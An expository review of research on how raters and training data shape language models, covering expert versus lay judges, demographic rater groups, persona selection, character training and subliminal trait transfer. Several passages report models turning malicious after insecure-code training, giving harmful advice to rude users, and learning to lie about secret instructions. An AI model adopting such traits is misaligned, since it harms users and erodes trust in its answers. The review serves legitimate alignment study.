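The clearest disagreement between experts and lay people is about literary writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all with or working toward a master's degree in creative writing. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) followed identical instructions to imitate passages by 50 well-known authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

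The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on a different living author's books. The table shows how often each group chose the AI's passage. The figures for models given only instructions and examples are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Question and type of AI | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, instructions and examples only | 27% | 57% |
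| Better writing, fine-tuned on the author's books | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, instructions and examples only | 29% | 51% |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned on the author's books | 74% | 80% |

The groups leaned in opposite directions on the quality of ordinary AI prose, which matters much more for training than the small gap in MultiPref. Under the same two-style calculation, with β at 0.1, training on the readers' choices would produce a model that wrote in the AI's original style about 95% of the time, while training on the writers' choices would nearly eliminate that style. Nobody ran this experiment, but the calculation shows how a developer's choice of raters could determine a model's prose style.

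Writers also agreed with one another much more than readers did. For the quality of ordinary AI prose, kappa was 0.41 among writers and 0.08 among readers. Writers rejected passages that an AI detector could identify partly because of clichés and similar habits.

The writers' high agreement is good evidence that they share a standard, but it doesn't show whether that standard reflects skill in reading or a convention of American writing programs. They had studied in similar programs, where they may have learned to dislike the same things, and they were judging work by their peers. There are no correct answers to check their judgments against, so we can't conclude that they knew better. Judgments from editors, or from writers trained in another country, could help distinguish skill from convention.

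#### How the two groups explained their choices

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared the written reasons of 131 lay judges with those of the same 28 writers. Both groups were asked to write two to five sentences and refer to details in the passages. The writers' explanations averaged 126 words and the lay judges' 79.

Lay judges often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. Writers more often quoted a line and discussed its imagery, syntax or point of view. One lay judge complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for writing long sentences. The judge clearly preferred shorter ones and perhaps didn't know Wallace's work, though a reader who did could have the same complaint.

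Experts didn't always apply the standards they said they held. One writer, after learning that AI had written a passage they preferred, admitted they had been "looking primarily for just readability". Without the follow-up interview, researchers might have taken that choice for expert literary judgment.

These explanations provide one of the few direct comparisons of how experts and lay people word their feedback. A model trained to reproduce the writers' explanations would probably learn to write longer critiques with more quotations, but the researchers didn't train one.

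#### Training on an expert's own prose

The fine-tuned models show what can happen when a model trains on expert writing. Each was a copy of GPT-4o that learned to produce passages from one author's books, given the author's name and a description of what happened in each passage. One AI detector flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions and examples, but 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Experts and lay raters both found the fine-tuned models' passages closer to the original author's style than the human imitations were.

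This is strong evidence that a model can learn one person's manner from that person's prose. It is weaker evidence about feedback, because the authors wrote novels and memoirs rather than critiques. The closest equivalent would be fine-tuning a model on one expert's ideal answers. The prompts also asked for a particular author's style, so the models learned to write that way on request. These tests didn't cover whether the style would appear in answers to unrelated questions.

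### Can we recover an expert's criteria from comments?

Experts often find it hard to say what they are looking for, but the comments they leave on drafts contain clues. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tried to turn such comments into a list of criteria:

1. A model reads a set of drafts with comments on particular passages and writes a rubric that might explain them.
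2. Given the rubric and a marked passage, a model predicts the comment and notes which criteria it used.
3. A judge model compares the prediction with the real comment and scores it from 0 to 10. It looks for the same concern at the same level of detail.
4. A model revises the rubric, using each prediction's score and the criteria behind it. The cycle repeats ten times.

On new drafts, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the initial rubric and 4.93 with the refined one. When the model was given three similar past comments instead of a rubric, the score was 3.97. A general description of what a reviewer cares about therefore helped more than a few examples.

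Much of the improvement came from artificial data. In seven of the nine tasks, a model had written the comments from an existing rubric, so there was a definite list of criteria to recover, and scores rose by an average of 2.4 points. The other two tasks used comments from people. Scores rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for reviews of research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essay reviews. The gain on the proposals is smaller than the variation between repeated runs without a rubric, so it may be due to chance.

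Human reviewers may be harder to summarize because they are less consistent, or because a model can already guess the more predictable comments. The essay score was already nearly 8 without a rubric, which left little to learn about those reviewers. The judge was a model, and the researchers acknowledge they still need to check its scores against human judgment.

The rubric for research proposals is informative even though it is based on a single reviewer. Its initial version had five criteria, including missing citations, vague research questions and informal or dramatic language in place of a neutral scientific tone. After refinement it had nine, one of which described what the reviewer praised. The objection to dramatic language probably reflects an academic convention, though the reviewer may also just dislike it. The rubric also lists infeasible methods, which take knowledge to notice,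 but it doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of criteria.

The method can't capture an expert's ability to find problems, because the researchers tell the model which passage the expert commented on. It also discards most of the expert's phrasing, since a friendly comment and a curt one can express the same concern. Discarding the phrasing could help a developer who wants an expert's judgment without the expert's manner.

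The expert's tastes could still influence the model through the criteria. A rule against dramatic language would affect a model's tone even if the model never trained on the expert's own sentences. But the expert can read a written rubric, so a developer could ask them which criteria prevent mistakes, which are customary in the field and which are personal preferences, then decide which to keep.

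## Do models take on the values of the people who rated them?

An expert can read a rubric and point out which criteria are personal preferences. Scores don't come with written criteria, but researchers can look for raters' values by comparing models trained on different people's scores. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with groups of raters that differed in gender, politics and ethnicity.

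### Separate models for separate groups

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers on five traits, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings of 1,761 different answers. The raters had a short definition of each trait and a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They wrote no critiques, so the experiment tests whether their judgment affected the models, not whether their wording did.

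All the prompts concerned gender, and some were openly hostile to women. A small model without safety filters wrote the answers, sometimes after being told to respond as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Raters disagreed on an answer's score about 85% of the time.

The groups also gave different ratings on average. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a comparable man would have about a 45% chance. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants'.

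The researchers then trained seven small open models with DPO, using a separate copy of each model for each group. Both groups in a comparison contributed the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and judged whether each answer showed emotional awareness. The table shows the combined results for all seven models.

| Groups compared | Trait | Group that gave higher ratings | Group whose models scored higher | Gap between models |
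|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives | Liberals | 0.049 |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | Black participants | White participants | 0.046 |
| Women and men | Toxicity | Women | Men | 0.035 |

A gap of 0.049 means that the judge found emotional awareness in about five more answers out of every hundred. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised the score by 0.083, so the choice of raters made a difference more than half that size. Gender mattered less, since training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between women's and men's feedback.

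### Why generous raters trained lower-scoring models

It makes sense that women, who saw more toxicity, trained less toxic models. But the groups that saw more emotional awareness trained models that showed less of it, which seems backwards.

But DPO uses only which of two answers was rated higher, not how high the ratings were. Suppose liberals give a warm answer 4 points and a cold one 2, while conservatives give them 5 and 3. Both groups prefer the warm answer, so they would produce the same training pair, and rating every answer more generously wouldn't change what the model learns.

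The groups must therefore have differed in some other way. Generous raters may distinguish less between answers. If conservatives gave both answers a 4, the pair would be a tie, and DPO would learn nothing from it. This explanation would fit all three comparisons, since the stricter group's ratings always produced the models that scored better. Ali and colleagues don't report how often each group's ratings tied, so we can't check it.

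The groups may also have different standards for emotional awareness. If GPT-4o-mini judges by a standard closer to White raters', a model that perfectly learned Black raters' standard would still score lower. The gap would then measure how far each group's standard is from the judge's, and would not be evidence that Black raters had made the models less sensitive to emotion.

When models trained on different groups' ratings differed in one trait, they did not differ significantly in the other. For instance, models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness were about as toxic as those trained on conservatives'. Yet the two traits are related, since training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness also lowered toxicity by about 0.15. A proportional effect would have made the liberals' and conservatives' models differ in toxicity by about 0.09, which should have been detectable.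 The two groups' feedback therefore seems to have differed in something narrower than general niceness. The result for gender is less informative, because a proportional effect on emotional awareness would have been only about 0.01.

### How reliable are the gaps?

People in the same group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learned a rough average that many of the women wouldn't have endorsed.

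Repeating the experiment on seven models makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one model, but all seven were trained on ratings from the same people, so it could still be a quirk of the sample. Only 138 participants were Black, and they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. A different 138 Black participants might have produced a different gap. The researchers could test this by repeatedly splitting all the raters into random groups of that size, training a model on each, and counting how often a gap of 0.046 appears by chance.

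The AI judge agreed with human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers. If its mistakes were random, they would mostly make differences between groups harder to detect, but if it consistently favored one group's standard, it could create apparent differences. It would help to have the original raters compare the finished models. If conservatives preferred the models trained on conservatives' feedback, that would be much better evidence that the models had taken on something those raters valued.

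The results may not carry over to current assistants either. The models were "uncensored" versions, and two of the seven did no better than guessing on a test of general knowledge. They were often toxic to begin with, so the ratings could reduce their toxicity a lot. Men's and women's ratings would have much less effect on the toxicity of a model that is rarely toxic.

### What to do when raters disagree

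Ali and colleagues also tested how processing ratings differently affects a model. They combined everyone's toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on each version.

| Treatment of the ratings for each answer | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them and round to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | −0.146 |
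| Keep only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did, possibly because it supplied more data. Answers had about three ratings each, so keeping them all gave roughly three times as many labels. Requiring unanimity left only about 15% of the answers, or some 260, which probably explains much of its poor result.

The number of labels can't explain the whole gap, though. Averaging, like majority vote, gives one label per answer, but it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Suppose three people rate one answer's toxicity 2, 2 and 5, and another's 2, 2 and 2. Majority vote gives both answers a 2, so they tie. Averaging gives them 3 and 2, which makes a usable training pair. Averaging may therefore have produced more pairs from the same number of labels, but the researchers don't report how many pairs each method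 produced.

Majority vote also works badly with three raters and five categories, because all three can easily choose different ratings. The researchers broke such ties at random, which may be why majority vote did barely better than using one rater.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views. Their results support using every rating, but not necessarily keeping a record of the disagreement. Averaging the ratings counts even one person's objection, though the average doesn't show whether anyone disagreed. The experiment measured only toxicity, so it can't show whether the people in the minority would have preferred the resulting model.

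Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales, by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The researchers created the shorter scales by merging categories from the original ratings, and for the two-point scale they dropped the neutral ones. Merging "agree" with "strongly agree" turns some preferences into ties, so a loss of training pairs could again explain part of the difference.

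These technical decisions affected toxicity more than the raters' gender. Using all the ratings instead of the majority vote changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's feedback. The training algorithm mattered even more. With ratings of both traits combined, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers, lowered it by only 0.020. A developer could recruit a balanced group of raters and still lose most of their influence when processing the ratings.

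### Whose opinions do finished models express?

Before researchers trained models on different groups' ratings, they compared finished models with opinion polls. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

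For a question with N ordered options, the similarity between a model and a group is

1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If there are four options, everyone in a group picks the first, and the model always picks the second, W is 1 and the similarity is about 0.67. The researchers averaged this over all the questions. The table compares an OpenAI base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback.

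| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

text-davinci-003 was less similar than davinci to all four groups, but it lost less similarity with liberal and wealthy Americans, which is why people often describe the change as a shift toward them. Much of the loss came from text-davinci-003 typically giving one option a probability above 0.99, while people in any group disagree with one another. For example, it gave a probability of over 99% to approving of Joe Biden, which exaggerates liberal opinion. Training that amplifies slight majorities could produce this exaggeration.

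Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled the InstructGPT labelers, who were mostly young and had college degrees. Almost none of the labelers were over 65, a group that all the models represented poorly. But the researchers warn against inferring that the labelers caused the match, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed what data or workers it used for its commercial models.

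The labelers' nationalities are another reason for caution. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that about half of OpenAI's crowdworkers were Filipino or Bangladeshi. The polls covered only Americans, so they can't show whether a model resembles people in Manila or Dhaka. A resemblance to educated American liberals might reflect views that educated people in several countries share, but it could also come from the researchers' instructions or the example answers. Feedback training also didn't always produce this resemblance. AI21's feedback-trained model resembled roughly the same groups as the base models did.

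### Values from other stages of training

Newer experiments measure a model's opinions during training instead of guessing afterward where they came from. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, pausing regularly to ask them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

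Supervised fine-tuning on example answers had a large effect on the opinions models expressed. In WildChat, a dataset of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, about 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. Training a small Llama model on it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, where 67% of the relevant answers were supportive, made it more supportive instead. Other models wrote the answers in both datasets, so these opinions did not come directly from human raters.

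Preference training on two standard datasets, *UltraFeedback* and Anthropic's early data, then changed the models' opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, and on most measures it was about 0.1 or less. But "minimal" seems too strong for climate change, where the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, and by 0.27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO.

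The researchers suspected that the chosen and rejected answers were too similar in their values. If both answers support immigration and one is friendlier, a rater's choice can teach the model to be friendly but not which side to take on immigration. To test this, the team had a model write 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When they always marked the supportive answer as the better one, DPO raised a small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. When they always chose the opposing answer, opposition rose by 0.46. PPO still barely changed the model, probably because of its drift penalty.

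Raters could therefore have strong political opinions that never affect the model, because they rarely get to choose between political positions. In Ali and colleagues' study, though, the answers probably differed in values as well as style, because the model that wrote them was sometimes told to promote equality and sometimes to answer as a believer in patriarchy. This may help explain why the researchers found differences between groups.

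Some of a reward model's values predate all human feedback. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word in their vocabularies as an answer. Models built on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love", more than models built on Llama, which leaned toward words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success". Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, yet one scored "Love" highest and the other "Freedom".

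The researchers found the same difference in the original Gemma and Llama models, before any preference training. It also appeared when they trained their own reward models with the same data and settings, and it was hard to remove with more data. One-word answers are an unusual test, and the researchers didn't train chat models with these reward models. Still, someone who saw only the rewards might have thought that one group of raters valued freedom and another valued family, when the same people had rated the answers for both.

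Ali and colleagues used the same starting models for both groups in each comparison, so inherited values alone can't explain the gaps. Opinions in a commercial model are much harder to trace, because the developer's choice of base model and example answers may matter more than its choice of raters.

### Different raters, different favorites

Researchers can measure how much the choice of raters affects which model seems best without training a model. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was designed for questions like this. The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, asked about their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI, then had them talk with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they liked best. The slider recorded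 a score out of 100, which participants couldn't see. They had no guideline on what makes an answer good.

Participants also wrote a comment after each conversation, averaging 29 words. PRISM therefore links both scores and short critiques to individual people. The models had instructions to stay under 50 words, which should have kept length from deciding most of the ratings.

People in the survey broadly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, rating them 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average. Their stated preferences were only weakly related to how they explained their choices in conversation. A developer who writes principles from a survey may therefore train a rather different model from one who uses the same people's ratings.

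The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B placed seven positions higher among participants in Africa than overall, while a small Llama model placed seven lower among those in Asia. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since rankings based on 100 people varied a lot, and some may reflect what people talked about. But individuals disagreed even when they asked nearly identical questions.

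Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group pick one model for everybody. In the US sample, a model chosen by 100 men tended to suit the population less well than one chosen by 100 representative people. When 100 White people chose, the whole population was slightly better off on average than with a representative group, but non-White people were worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favorite among the four they saw.

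These simulations concern choices between finished models. Training on the same ratings could reduce the disagreement by producing a model that more people liked, or increase it by amplifying the majority's tastes.

### Do the ratings reflect real preferences?

All this assumes that raters have preferences to pass on. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often make up an opinion when a task requires one. They looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases (about 20%). In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was, the scores differed that much in 36% of cases, although the paired prompts were less alike.

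Some of the contradictions were extreme. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given conflicting scores to an identical prompt and answer. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, 14 an opinion formed on the spot, 4 a problem with the task, and 1 a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers selected the cases for being contradictory. PRISM also showed several answers at once, so someone might reasonably score a greeting lower when it appeared beside a better one, which would reflect a real but relative preference.

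Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' errors weren't neutral. In PluriHarms, less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. This could partly be a side effect of the scale, since someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the pattern is real, adding more raters wouldn't remove it the way it averages out random errors.

The group differences that Ali and colleagues found may reflect different understandings of the question. The definition of emotional awareness mentioned both identifying and considering the user's emotions. If one group mainly looked for answers that named an emotion and another for answers that responded kindly, their ratings would differ even if they valued both equally. Repeating the questions wouldn't reveal this, because each rater could be perfectly consistent. Researchers would have to ask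 people how they interpreted the trait. Inconsistent ratings are probably a smaller concern. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics and ideology barely predicted who was inconsistent, so random answers should usually shrink the gaps between groups rather than create them.

Even if the objection is right, raters can still leave an imprint. A model can learn a pattern from ratings whether it comes from a deep conviction, a misreading or the order of answers on a screen, and the effect on users would be just as real. But calling the pattern "conservative values" implies that conservatives would make the same judgment next month, in response to a differently worded question. Ali and colleagues collected each judgment only once. Repeating even a small share of the items, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would show which group differences were stable enough to be called values.

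## Does a model take on a persona implied by its feedback?

Feedback covers only some of a model's traits. Ali and colleagues' raters scored toxicity and emotional awareness, for example, but nobody asked them about humor. Training might change only the traits that raters reward, or it might also change traits they never considered, because traits appear together in human writing.

A persona is a consistent character that a model can adopt, with its own manner and values. Suppose a developer trains a model on blunt, technical answers, the kind an emergency physician might write. The model might also start making dark jokes or expressing distrust of herbal remedies, although neither appeared in those answers.

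### The persona selection hypothesis

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the version of this idea they use at Anthropic. A base model has to predict text by many kinds of people, so it learns to simulate many personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Training the model to give an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

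The strictest version treats each training answer as evidence about who is writing, using Bayes' rule:

new odds of a physician = old odds × P(answer, if a physician wrote it) / P(answer, if a layperson wrote it)

Suppose the odds of a physician persona rather than a layperson one start at 1 to 9, and a physician would be twice as likely as a layperson to give each training answer. Ten independent answers multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to about 114 to 1. If physicians recommend a checkup in 60% of answers about symptoms and laypeople do so in 10%, the chance that the model recommends one rises from 15% to nearly 60%. This could happen even if none of the ten answers were about symptoms.

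Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong, since models also learn some new things in post-training. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the broader hypothesis explains.

The best evidence that models take on an implied persona comes from narrow training with surprisingly broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people. A model trained to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the 19th century. The persona hypothesis accounts for both results, because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, and someone who uses the old names is more likely to be writing in the 19th century.

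It also explains why training on the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly harmful when the user's prompt explicitly asks for such code, since writing bad code on request is a sign of obedience rather than malice.

Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions secret. Raters could reward the model for answering questions about them with either "I don't know" or "I can't say." Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so the hypothesis predicts that rewarding it will make the model more willing to lie about other things.

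#### Whose persona?

These experiments trained models on answers, not on critiques or on different people's choices. This matters because a rater's persona can differ from the persona of the answers they choose. If a gruff rater consistently picks warm answers, the training data points to a warm Assistant, not a gruff one. Raters could pass on a whole persona through their choices only if they favored answers that sounded like themselves.

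A critique contains its writer's own voice, but the model learns to write critiques as a critic, not as the Assistant. Whether the critic's persona would affect the Assistant is a separate question.

### The narrower explanation

Models may instead learn only the traits that training rewarded. The results of Ali and colleagues suggest this, since differences between groups' feedback affected emotional awareness but had no matching effect on toxicity.

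The two explanations are hard to separate because people often reward traits by accident. If warm answers tend to contain emojis, people who prefer warmth will reward emojis too, which can explain why emojis spread without involving a persona. An unexpected trait supports the persona hypothesis only if the training data didn't already favor it. The insecure code data meets this condition fairly well, because it contained no statements about harming people.

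Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, could help researchers look for unexpected traits. As Lambert explains, the method starts with a description of a trait and compares the model's internal activity in two groups of answers:

v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Adding a multiple of v to the activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. Researchers can also measure how far training has moved a model along v. Marks and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues found such vectors for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and that both training data and instructions or examples in a prompt could shift a model along them.

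A researcher could therefore train a model on blunt feedback and use vectors to check for traits that the feedback never mentioned. The results could be misleading, because a single vector can combine several things. The "evil" vector's components include insults, manipulation and conspiracy theories, so a model that had only become ruder might appear more evil.

### Building a character from written principles

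Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, deliberately gave three small open models 11 different personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. Their method, a variation on Constitutional AI, has three stages:

1. People write about ten first-person statements describing a persona. One for the humorous persona concerns gentle teasing.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts while playing the persona. The small model answers the same prompts normally. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
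3. The small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. Fine-tuning on these strengthens the persona.

To measure the effect of training, the researchers repeatedly gave a model two traits from a list of about 150 and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model then guessed the choice from the answer. Training made the models choose the traits in the written statements more often and opposing traits less often, although the statements described only what the researchers wanted. Models trained on the loving persona, for example, chose arrogance less often. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona.

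Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learned the intent of the statements, not just their literal content. That may be right, but the training data could also explain the result more directly. GLM presumably avoided arrogance in its answers while playing a loving character, so DPO could have rewarded humility in many pairs. All three models learned from GLM, which may be why they became so similar. GLM was also the judge, so the test may partly measure agreement with GLM's version of a loving character.

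The personas carried over to new situations. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model wrote the next. The trained model rarely dropped its persona after the ordinary first reply. A classifier tried to identify the persona from the second reply. For Llama, its F1 score, which is 1 when every identification is right, was 0.79 after the DPO stage and 0.95 after the full training.

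The most important result for feedback writers may be that only a page of human-written principles gave a model a recognizable character. However, a second model had to turn those principles into thousands of answers, and the first model picked up the second model's habits too.

### Traits that the training data barely mentions

*Story Imprinting* (2026) offers a stricter test of whether unstated traits can spread. Researchers fine-tuned Kimi K2.6 on 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In some versions, the helper's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, but the helper never mentioned it and still gave good advice. After training, the model became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. No character in the stories had made such a choice, so the model couldn't simply have copied one.

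The same project trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helper giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of test conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations. A small share of the data can therefore teach a model a new trait, but the trait was narrow and appeared only when the user was rude.

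Although the characters in these stories were all human, the Assistant took on their traits, especially those of characters it already resembled. In one experiment, polite helpers responded to a certain phrase by talking about bees, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained model talked about bees more often than crows. Characters from universities such as Yale also influenced it more than otherwise identical characters from less famous universities.

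This makes it more plausible that a critic's persona could affect a model that learns to write critiques, even though the critic isn't the Assistant. A polite, knowledgeable critic might have more influence than a dismissive one. But stories describe a character's behavior at length, whereas a 70-word critique reveals much less about its writer. The researchers also didn't train on any critiques.

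*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that DPO, which trains a model on choices between answers, changed which brands open models picked. The researchers searched OLMo 3's and Tülu 3's public training data for advice requests in 26 categories and found almost no examples that could have taught these picks. This is evidence against the narrowest view, that a model learns only about the subjects in its preference data. It isn't clear evidence of a persona, though, because the data could still favor certain brands indirectly. Models also judged half of OLMo 3's pairs and rated all the answers in Tülu 3's preference data, so the taste in brands can't be attributed to human raters.

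### How the goblins got out

Training a model on one trait can change its other traits, or it can make the same trait appear in other situations. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is mainly an example of the second. It spread from the Nerdy personality to ordinary answers, even though OpenAI had applied the Nerdy reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy.

The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the release of GPT-5.1, well before anyone found the cause. OpenAI later compared answers that contained these words with answers to the same training problems that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with the words.

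Training therefore rewarded the model for mentioning goblins, though unintentionally, as the narrower explanation requires. The published parts of the Nerdy instructions call for playful language but don't mention goblins. OpenAI doesn't report whether ordinary answers also became more playful or more enthusiastic about science. Such changes would be better evidence that the whole persona had spread.

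The spread is also easy to overstate. The shares OpenAI reported imply that the average Nerdy answer mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average ordinary answer. Goblin mentions grew by a similar proportion in both during training, so ordinary answers gained far fewer of them.

The example answers used in fine-tuning then helped the habit outlast the personality. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

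#### Predicting the spread

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which cites the goblins, investigates whether the spread of a habit depends on how the persona used in training relates to the model's default one. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) looks for a numerical pattern. Its researchers fine-tuned models on personas and measured how often each persona appeared in situations like those in training (p) and in unfamiliar ones (q). The two rates often followed the relationship

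Φ⁻¹(q) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope b shows how quickly the persona spreads as training strengthens it. For example, if a is −1 and b is 1, raising p from 50% to 84% raises q from 16% to 50%. If b is only 0.5, q reaches just 31%.

For an unsafe persona, the slope was steeper when the researchers trained only a few early layers of the network than when they trained only later ones. The breadth of an imprint may therefore depend partly on technical choices unrelated to who wrote the feedback.

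### Why subliminal learning is different

Some experiments seem to show that a model can pass on almost any trait through almost any data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers.
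2. They discard any output that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal, and it sometimes picks cats more often than before.

In these experiments, where a student model could pick up a teacher model's love of cats from numbers, the two usually started as the same model. Training one copy to imitate another's output, even on numbers, tends to move its weights toward the other's, and this can bring along unrelated traits. A person has no weights in common with the model, so this explanation can't apply to human writing or support the idea that a critique of a rice recipe could pass on its writer's politics.

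A shared origin is not strictly necessary, however. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) paired small models that differed in starting weights, training data order or design. They measured the share of students that favored the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. By chance, this share would rarely be much above 4%.

| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among those students, in percentage points |
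|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits transferred between unrelated models, but much more weakly. A likely reason, given in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), is that most of the effect depends on how a particular model represents a trait internally. People differ from a language model far more than Pythia differs from OLMo, so any comparable effect from human writing would probably be weaker still. Nobody has ruled out such an effect, because the teachers in these experiments were all models.

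The effect can also weaken or disappear when the prompt or training method changes. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the same general instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them. They saw no effect when they updated all of the model's weights instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues did see transfer after updating all the weights of a Pythia model, so this limit doesn't always apply.

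#### A preference hidden in scores

Choices and scores can also carry these signals, and they seem closer to human feedback. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, the student, write lists of numbers and another copy, the judge, choose between them. After DPO on the judge's choices, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. When the researchers swapped the winners and losers, it was 7.9 points lower.

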